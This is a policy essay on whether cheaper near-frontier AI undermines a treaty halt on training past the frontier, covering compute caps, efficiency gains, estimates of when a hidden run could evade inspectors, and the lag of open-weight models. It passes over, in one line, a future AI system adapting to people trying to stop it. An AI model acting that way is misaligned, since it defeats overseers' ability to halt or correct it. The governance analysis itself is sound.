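# Does the spread of near-frontier AI undermine a halt on going beyond the frontier?

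## What a halt would limit, and the two claims about catch-up

A halt on frontier AI is a proposed agreement, backed by enforcement, that nobody builds AI beyond a set level. The frontier is the highest capability any AI model has reached at a given date. Most people who propose a halt want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before researchers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

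A common objection to a halt is that it would be hard to maintain with so many companies and countries close behind the leaders. Each year, more of them can cheaply match the previous year's best AI. Defenders of a halt answer that matching an old level is different from exceeding it, which still takes a great deal of hardware that inspectors can find.

### Training a model and running one

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training process sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against huge amounts of data, and the model's abilities emerge from that process. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Large runs take 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) or more. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per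 second, and analysts compare clusters built from different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, noted that Apple's M4 Max chip, which is used in laptops, can run OpenAI's GPT-OSS models locally. These models are open-weight, which means anyone with enough hardware can download the trained parameters and use them. Training the larger GPT-OSS model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which requires a data center.

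Post-training, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further, for example to make it better at reasoning or following instructions, falls between the two activities.

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods and data that lowers the computation needed for a given capability. MIRI's staff cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year, and they suspect the recent pace is faster.

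### Why the proposals cap computation

A halt is meant to limit capability. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and with a dangerous model that may be too late. But they can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins. Outsiders can check this too, because the computation happens on chips that inspectors can count and watch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for.

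Computation is only a rough proxy for a model's capability and risk, though. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says it corresponds to performance "with occasional surprising leaps". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models pose little danger and some small ones could pose a lot. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

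In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four give a figure. One is *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and several co-authors.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Bans processing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure |
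| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The 10^25 entry is less firm than it looks, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite and focus on how to enforce a cap of any size. Miotti's figure has also risen a thousandfold since *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which started the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

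The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, which changes who can afford to train a model at the limit. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars. At the same rate, a 10^27 run would cost about a billion. Aguirre chose 10^27 in 2025 because it was larger than any training run up to then, so that cap left some room above the frontier, while MIRI's is well below it.

### MIRI's case for a low cap

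MIRI's staff say they want the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. They write that "unfortunately, nobody knows" how much computation is too much, and that nobody knows how much is needed for superintelligence or for an AI that can do AI research by itself.

Forecasting cannot reliably show in advance what a model will be able to do. The best-known tool is the scaling law, a fitted curve that relates training computation to a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. Companies fit these curves to small trial runs to predict how a big model will turn out. But the error score does not directly measure what a model can do in the world, so a forecaster has to work out how it relates to some real ability, which is hard. The curves also assume that methods and data stay fixed, and both were improving fast when MIRI published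 its draft in late 2025.

There are further reasons to set the number lower. Frontier models already looked close to some dangerous abilities, and AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. MIRI's staff also think ignorance calls for caution. They compare the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right move is to brake. They also expected any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time a 10^24 run would produce a more capable model than it did when they wrote.

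The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify 10^24 in particular. If nobody knows the dangerous amount, it could be lower, and MIRI's staff admit that their threshold is a gamble. A reader commenting on MIRI's post raised the possibility that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. No inspectors could enforce a ban at that scale, so the reader thought any plan should avoid depending on one.

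A low cap is also harder to enforce, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much less noticeable than one of 10^26 on 100,000. MIRI's staff point this out themselves but decided not to give it much weight. The treaty would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. They concede that a cluster of that size probably can't be monitored reliably, but they note that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

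### A cap on computation is not a cap on capability

A halt could cap capability, forbidding AI that can do more than a set level, or cap compute, forbidding training runs above a set number of FLOP. The drafters of an agreement can try to make the two caps match on the day it starts. But as methods improve, the same computation produces more capable AI, so a training run within the compute cap could eventually exceed the capability cap.

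If training becomes three times as efficient each year, which is MIRI's figure, a run at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needed about 4 × 10^24, in roughly fifteen months. After two years, it could do what takes 9 × 10^24 today. To keep capability from rising, the authorities would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. After four years, the cap would be near 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's treaty requires no approval or monitoring.

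A cap set well below the frontier therefore leaves a margin, because developers who obey it can't surpass the best existing model until methods improve enough for the largest legal training run to match that model. A fixed cap at or above the frontier leaves no such margin, so every gain in efficiency lets someone go further without breaking the rule.

Drafters have proposed ways to deal with this problem. Under Miotti's 2023 treaty, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, which Miotti expects will have to come down. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel reset the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. MIRI would also restrict research into better training methods because, according to its *Summary*, advances in algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a dangerous AI.

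### Who stands at the cap

"More actors at the cap" also runs together two groups of very different size.

The smaller group can train a model at that level from scratch, which takes chips, data and engineers as well as money. MIRI's *Summary* puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. One company can account for several of those models, so the number of capable developers is lower.

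The larger group can run a model that someone else trained and released. They need only a download and suitable hardware. One good laptop can be enough for a mid-sized model, though the largest models still need a server. No treaty can recall copies that people already have, and Aguirre advises regulators to assume that users will strip out a released model's safeguards if they can.

MIRI's agreement would leave this larger group mostly alone. People could legally keep and use every model that predates the agreement, including those above the 10^24 line, and could post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. The two groups matter for different reasons. Someone who can train at the cap might one day train past it, while someone who can only run a downloaded model can use or misuse what already exists. The distinction is slightly unclear, since post-training can make a model more capable, and so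 can letting it compute for longer on each problem. MIRI's staff list both as poorly understood.

### The two claims

Those who doubt that a halt can last argue that improving methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach any fixed level of capability. A halt holds the best level still, so on this view more actors catch up to it every year, and each is then a short step from exceeding it. Inspectors who began with a few giant data centers would end up having to monitor server rooms in ordinary buildings, and missing just one would be enough for the halt to fail.

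Some of the clearest statements of this worry come from people who want a halt. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and could eventually come within reach of terrorist groups. Aguirre concedes that if the efficiency gains seen in image recognition also held for the most capable systems, a limit on computation would not stay useful for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States, pausing alone, would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next actor caught up. They conclude that an agreement must come soon and cover everyone, but a skeptic can conclude from the same premises that any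 agreement would work only for a limited time.

The opposing claim is that others will catch up to the frontier, but that this doesn't break the halt. If a hundred companies match an old model, the frontier has not moved, and MIRI's treaty would allow a world full of frontier-level AI. The treaty has to prevent anyone from building a system more capable than any that exists. Scher and colleagues argue that this is feasible to police because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Aguirre contrasts hardware with software, which anyone can copy and send across a border for almost nothing. Miotti names the bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. A proposal known as Plan A relies on the same bottlenecks. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance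 State* describes the plan as tracking AI chips so that neither China nor the United States could defect from a deal.

For a while, both claims can be true. Let R be the computation that someone needs, at a given date, to build AI above the agreed level of capability, and let H be the largest run that person could hide. The halt is enforceable while R is larger than H. Koopmanschap and Barten make much the same point with their "enforcement breaking point", the facility size below which an enforcement method stops working. *Is a pause enforceable?*, the post announcing their paper, puts the breaking point for finding hidden chips at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is actively concealing them. Neither side disputes that R has been falling, but they disagree about how long it will stay above H.

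That leaves four questions that evidence can speak to.

1. How fast do others reach the cap? The lag between the first model at a given level and its followers can be measured, and so can the yearly fall in training cost.
2. Do the same gains carry anyone past the cap? A trick that makes an old result cheap may do little for the best result, and some improvements pay off only in very large runs, which a halt would forbid.
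3. Would anyone notice a run past the cap? That depends on how many chips it takes, how well their owner hides them and who is looking.
4. Which group could do the greater harm, the many who hold a model at the cap or the few who might build one above it? A halt could succeed completely against the few and still leave the many with everything they need for a serious attack.

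## Theory: falling training costs when the frontier stands still

Both sides agree that training a model of any given quality gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how this affects the gap between well-funded and poorly funded developers. The paper considers a race in which nobody stops, but its model can serve as a rough theory of a halt if we assume that the leader stops advancing.

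### How money becomes performance

In the model, a developer has a sum of money, i, to spend on training. Hardware turns the money into a compute budget, b, in FLOP. How much computation the money buys depends on the chips of the day, which gives b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for hardware price performance. Training methods then turn the budget into a finished model with performance p. How well they do this is algorithmic efficiency, f_a. Joining the two steps gives

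p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance means something a tester can measure directly, such as the share of images a model labels correctly. Capability means what the model can do in the world, and it can jump while performance rises only slowly. For instance, language models went from failing at three-digit addition to managing it with a fairly small increase in training.

Both steps have improved quickly. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months as algorithms improved. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

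### The access effect and the performance effect

On a graph of model performance against investment, the curve slopes upward because more money buys a better model. When chips or methods improve, the whole curve moves up and to the left.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this movement. The access effect, read along a horizontal line, is that the price of a fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect, read along a vertical line, is that every developer gets a better model than before for the same spending.

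A made-up example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose a leading company can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a smaller firm 10^25 and a university group 10^23, and that methods become three times as efficient every year. The firm matches the leader's first model after 2.1 years, and the university group matches it after 6.3. But the leader uses the same improvements. After 2.1 years, its 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^27 at the start, so it still has ten times the firm's effective computation. If the first model could do something dangerous, the leader may now be the only one with a model that can do something worse.

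This result depends on the simplifying assumptions that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from every improvement, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three. In practice, AI companies' investment in computation rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the biggest spenders, and leading companies have become reluctant to publish their methods. Both trends widen the lead, although published or stolen weights narrow it.

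The curves are also conceptual. Heim and Pilz note in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the paper, that they make no claims about the slopes in their figures. The model therefore shows the direction of change but not its speed, which has to be measured.

### Freezing the top

Pilz and colleagues studied a situation similar to a halt, in which a task has a natural ceiling on performance. For example, software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement. Once a leader reaches such a ceiling, better methods hardly help it but continue to help everyone below, so its lead slowly disappears.

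A halt imposes a legal ceiling, so the leader in the example above now stays at its first model. The smaller firm still reaches that level after 2.1 years, but this time it draws even with the leader. The university group arrives four years later. So the skeptics are right that more developers will reach the cap. The leaders also lose the better model they might have used to defend everyone else. In a short passage on pausing, Pilz and colleagues warn that the access effect would let more and more developers build dangerous models during a long pause, and that even strict global oversight of computation might not fully control this.

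A legal ceiling, however, differs from a natural one such as 100% accuracy at reading digits, which no number of chips can exceed. Under a halt, the performance effect continues to raise the capability that a given budget could produce, even though the halt forbids using it. Two years later, the leader that stopped at 10^26 FLOP could use the same budget to build something well beyond the old frontier, and the firm that has just caught up could do so soon afterward. The leader may also have more chips by then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a lab that resumes after a pause with more computing power than it had before, and so passes the next milestones faster than if it had continued at full speed.

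Under a fixed compute cap, anyone with a large enough permitted budget could gradually move past the old frontier legally. The authorities can respond by lowering the cap, but that doesn't solve the problem of dangerous training runs on small clusters that nobody is watching. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) writes that a dangerous run will eventually fit inside such a cluster. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and argues that governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

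Catching up leaves the frontier where it was, as defenders of a halt argue, but the access effect and the performance effect both come from the same improvements in training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both how much less computation a fixed capability needs each year and how much more capability a fixed amount of computation yields. An improvement that lets a small firm match the frontier with 10^25 FLOP generally lets anyone with more computation go beyond it. Catch-up is therefore harmless to a halt only if methods also stop improving, or if everyone with enough computation to exploit the new ones is monitored.

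Researchers disagree about whether methods would stop improving during a halt. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of computation halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can do.

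The defenders could also reply that improvements that reduce the computation needed to reproduce old results may do little to produce new ones. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models AI research. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computation on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Tadepalli argues that a large amount of one cannot make up for a lack of the other, just as no number of first-year students adds up to one outstanding researcher. The analogy with a halt is imperfect because Tadepalli considers the computation used to run models, not to train them. Still, if most of the gains that let followers catch up only make AI more efficient at what it can already do, many followers could reach the cap without finding a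 way past it.

### How long a halt has

If methods keep improving, and the improvements help with new results as much as old ones, we can calculate how long it would take after a halt began before someone could secretly exceed the old frontier.

Let C be the computation needed to exceed the frontier on the day the halt begins (the starting value of R in the previous section), let D be the largest run that would go unseen (H in that section), and let g be the factor by which the needed computation falls each year. After one year, exceeding the frontier takes C/g. After t years, it takes C/g^t. The danger point comes when this amount has shrunk to D:

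C/g^T = D

Rearranging gives g^T = C/D, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(C/D) / ln(g)

If exceeding the frontier takes 100 times as much computation as anyone could hide, and the requirement falls threefold each year, T is 4.6 divided by 1.1, or about 4.2 years. The table shows how T changes with other inputs, all of them illustrative.

| C/D | g = 1.3 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
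|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 17.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 26.3 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

The values of g from 3 to 60 span the estimates that Barnett cites. The value of 1.3 represents a world in which limits on research are effective, or in which most progress needs ever larger training runs.

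The answer depends most on g. Moving down a column, from a ratio of 10 to a ratio of 1,000, triples the time available. Moving along a row, from g = 1.3 to g = 60, divides it by nearly 16. The ratio matters less because steady improvement divides the training requirement by g every year, so each time inspectors become able to detect runs ten times smaller, they add the same number of years (2.1 at g = 3). To double a halt of 4.2 years, inspectors would have to catch runs a hundred times smaller, or g would have to fall from 3 to about 1.7.

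In theory, that makes limits on research look more valuable than better detection, but such limits may be harder to check. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but notes that some could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Barnett also notes that a state unwilling to open its military data centers may be just as unwilling to open a classified research program.

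A ratio of 100 is not especially cautious. A thousand H100s running at full speed for a hundred days perform a little under 10^25 FLOP. If exceeding the frontier takes 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals, then C/D is a little over 100. But Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate only data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same threshold Koopmanschap and Barten give, and that finding smaller ones would be left to domestic authorities. If a cluster of 10,000 went undetected, the ratio would be about 12, and at g = 3 the cluster could exceed the frontier after just over two years.

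The formula also treats D as fixed. If people could keep adding better chips to hidden facilities, D would grow and the time would shrink further. If hidden computing power grew 1.4-fold a year, for example, the time would fall from 4.2 years to 3.2. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this need not happen if the authorities track every new AI chip from the factory, because inspectors would then have to find only the chips hidden before the agreement began.

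T is the earliest date at which a secret run becomes possible, not a forecast that somebody will carry one out. A hidden developer still needs the improved methods, good data and skilled engineers who keep quiet.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) contains the closest published analogue of this formula. It is an economic model of two rival countries that both pause, one of them six months behind the other. If the country that is behind cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it cheats after both have paused for a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The time falls, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same, because Gan assumes that the computing power each country owns doubles every six months. The numbers are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's judgments about a scenario.

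Gan's model also gives a reason for optimism that the simple formula leaves out. Followers learn from leaders, so when the leader stops, the cheating country takes twelve months to close a six-month gap. In the calibration, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the country ahead. After the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and must rely on its own research. A value of g measured during a race, when leading companies constantly show others what works, could therefore be too high for a halt. But this benefit shrinks as the rivals become more alike. With the leader's computing power and no help from copying, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months.

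### If cheap models converge on the best ones

Pilz and colleagues expect big spenders to keep their lead unless they run into a ceiling or sharply diminishing returns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns are the normal case. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for both developers, better hardware multiplies the effective computation each dollar buys by 1.4 a year and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. The meek developer's effective computation therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's about 14-fold.

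In computation, the rich developer pulls away forever. In performance, it doesn't. Gundlach and colleagues use a scaling law for a model's prediction error, which researchers call loss:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × F^(−0.155)

F is the effective computation used in training, and 1.7 is a floor that the error cannot fall below, however much training is done. Each tenfold increase in F removes about 30% of the error above the floor. The frontier developer soon has little of this error left to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty. With these figures, the gap between them peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The timing is sensitive to the scaling law, and an older version would put the peak at about ten years.

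This theory has two opposing implications for a cap. The first is that catch-up looks even more certain. In an ordinary race, a developer with a small budget gets ever closer to the frontier without reaching it, but a halt would stop the frontier moving and let that developer catch up. If the cost of training a model of given capability falls 3.9-fold a year, a $1,000 budget would be enough to match a $100 million model after a little over eight years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total computation may not be enough to keep frontier capability from becoming ubiquitous, and suggest that regulators also look at data, algorithms and new research.

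On the other hand, the same diminishing returns make exceeding the cap less rewarding. If ten times the computation removes only 30% of the remaining error, a secret run slightly larger than the permitted one produces a model that is only slightly better. Someone who wanted a large advantage would need a very large run, the kind inspectors are most likely to find. But a halt would then also prevent less harm than its supporters think, because the most capable illegal model would not be far ahead of the models everyone already had.

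This argument is too uncertain to rely on heavily. It assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Such models can go beyond imitating people. Small differences in loss may also correspond to large differences in ability, particularly when AI systems compete with each other. The evidence Gundlach and colleagues had in 2025 was mixed. Among models that cost about the same to run, the gap with the best was closing, but among models of similar size it seemed to be constant or growing.

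*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers and two colleagues, narrows the claim considerably. It proves that cheap and expensive models always converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure with no upper limit, they generally converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which barely grows. Whether cheap models catch up on an ability can therefore depend on how it is measured. The chance that a model completes a programming task that would take a person an hour cannot exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually catch up on that measure. The length of the longest task that a model can complete half the time has no upper limit, and there the frontier's lead keeps growing.

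Dangerous abilities divide in the same way. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon mostly requires crossing a threshold, and Fogelson and colleagues expect that many developers on small budgets could eventually cross it. Other abilities may have no limit that matters, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how fast an AI system adapts to people trying to stop it. Superintelligence sounds much more like these. If so, the convergence of cheap models on ordinary tests is weak evidence of how dangerous a model above the cap could be.

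It also affects the value of C. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. If a model above the cap becomes dangerous only when it makes half as many errors as the old frontier, then C is 90 times the computation needed to barely exceed the cap, and at g = 3 the halt gains about four more years. If a dangerous ability appears abruptly just above the cap, the halt gains no extra time.

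## Measurements of how fast others catch up

Researchers have measured both how long followers take to reach the frontier and how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. Most of the data on followers' lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. The most capable models have consistently been closed, so open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for followers.

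### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, ranks models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which gives every model a capability score and every benchmark (a standard test) a difficulty score, chosen so that the difference between the two predicts the model's result on the test. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. In October 2025, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023.

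In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the year so far and found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months and 8 index points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier had not been clearly ahead of it. Because index scores are uncertain, they refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. That threshold is generous to open-weight models, and requiring them to have the higher score outright raises the lag to six months.

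The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it was 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

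The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

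Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has one of the shortest lags. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, giving a lag of 64 days. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because it grows by one each day until a better open-weight model appears. A lag measured at release is therefore the lowest a model will ever have, whereas Epoch's daily average includes the wait between releases.

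Other models on Raschka's list were further behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175.

Open-weight models lag closed models the most on tests whose questions are kept private. The lag on each of 17 benchmarks is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model first doing the same. The recent lag is about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

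### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. There are at least three estimates of how far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, lags behind the frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of Epoch's index. Raschka's estimate of 95 days, from a third index, falls in between. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts on its own, and K3 is strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a closed model seven months older.

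*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 to be 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index, a shorter lag than AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the same model in cybersecurity.

Training toward public tests probably explains part of the difference in lag between public and private benchmarks. A developer who can see a test can train a model to score higher on it without improving the model as much at other tasks. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. If so, private benchmarks measure the lag more accurately, but the lag on real work could be longer still, because developers also train on the kinds of task that private tests tend to contain.

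Figures from private tests can also be inaccurate. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower a model's score. Some private tests have also been partly exposed to developers of closed models, which would raise the leaders' scores and make the lag look longer than it is.

Lags measured from release dates may also be too short, because leading companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, reached the public in June. Dating that level of capability from June therefore puts it about three and a half months late, assuming that the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later described. Followers may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American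 companies test theirs for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true gap. A halt would freeze the frontier at the best existing model, released or not, so the relevant lag is probably longer than the published ones.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's range fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's average rose slightly. Across the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has widened since. The evidence supports a lag of between three and ten months, depending on the ability measured.

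### How fast the computation for a fixed capability falls

A lag doesn't show how much computation followers need when they catch up. Estimates of how much that amount falls each year range from about threefold, the figure MIRI uses, to 60-fold, the highest Barnett cites.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* helps to explain why the range is so wide. Its main method has two steps. The researchers first took families of models that a developer had built to one recipe at several sizes, and measured how much capability rose with extra computation. They call this slope k. They then measured how much frontier models improved each year beyond what their extra computation could explain, a quantity they call Δb. The computation needed for a fixed capability then falls each year by a factor of

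e^(Δb/k)

With their average values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, this comes to about six.

A small error in the slope k changes the answer a lot because k is in the exponent, and the researchers had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. If the yearly gain is 0.3, the requirement falls 4.5-fold a year with Llama 2's slope of 0.20, but 12-fold with Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12. Once uncertainty in the yearly gain is included, the yearly reduction could be anywhere from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

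The result also depends on which models count:

- Following the most efficient models at each date, instead of the most capable, raises the central estimate from 6 to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Estimating k from every model with known training computation, instead of from single families, lowers the estimate to 2.7 for the most capable models and 3.5 for the most efficient. This is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more computation and better methods, so the calculation credits computation with some of what the methods achieved.
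- Including distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a stronger model, gives an estimate of about 5.

Distillation makes estimates of a follower's training compute slightly misleading. They leave out the compute that someone else used to train the stronger model, so gains that come from that model can look like the result of better methods. Developers rarely disclose how much they rely on distillation.

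As a direct check, the researchers divided the capability scale into overlapping bands, found the first model in each band with known training computation, and looked for later models in the same band that used less. Across ten bands, the training computation needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold. The two most capable bands showed only a 2-fold fall, but they contained just eight and six models. The researchers consider this method less reliable than their main one. Each band also covers about half a year of frontier progress, so a model at the bottom of a band can count as equal to one at the top.

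Comparing individual pairs of models in Epoch's October 2025 data can easily produce an extreme estimate of how fast the training computation needed for a given score falls. In June 2024, Google's Gemma 2 27B slightly outscored the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a tenth of the computation, which is a tenfold fall in a year. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 outscored the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about an eighth of the computation. An eightfold fall in six months works out at around 60-fold a year. But there is no evidence that methods everywhere improved that fast. DeepSeek may have been more efficient than Anthropic all along, in which case the 60-fold figure reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a change over time.

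The best-supported estimates therefore lie between about 3 and 10, and figures like 60 are better treated as a warning of what could happen than as the normal rate. This range is still wide, since moving from 3 to 10 roughly halves the time before a hidden developer could exceed a frozen frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes, without enough data to test it, that better methods save the same proportion of computation in small runs as in large ones.

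### What followers have spent, and how many there are

A common rule of thumb for a model's training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those active parameters count. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

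6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Kimi K3 is much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's own site. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) puts the number of active parameters at 104.2 billion. Training it took about 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used as much text as it did for K2, or about 2 × 10^25 if it used twice as much.

The table compares several followers with GPT-5, using Epoch's estimates of training computation. The costs are based on MIRI's rough rate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP.

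| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Rough cost of the run | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | $3 million | 141 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | $4 million | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $6 million | 148 |
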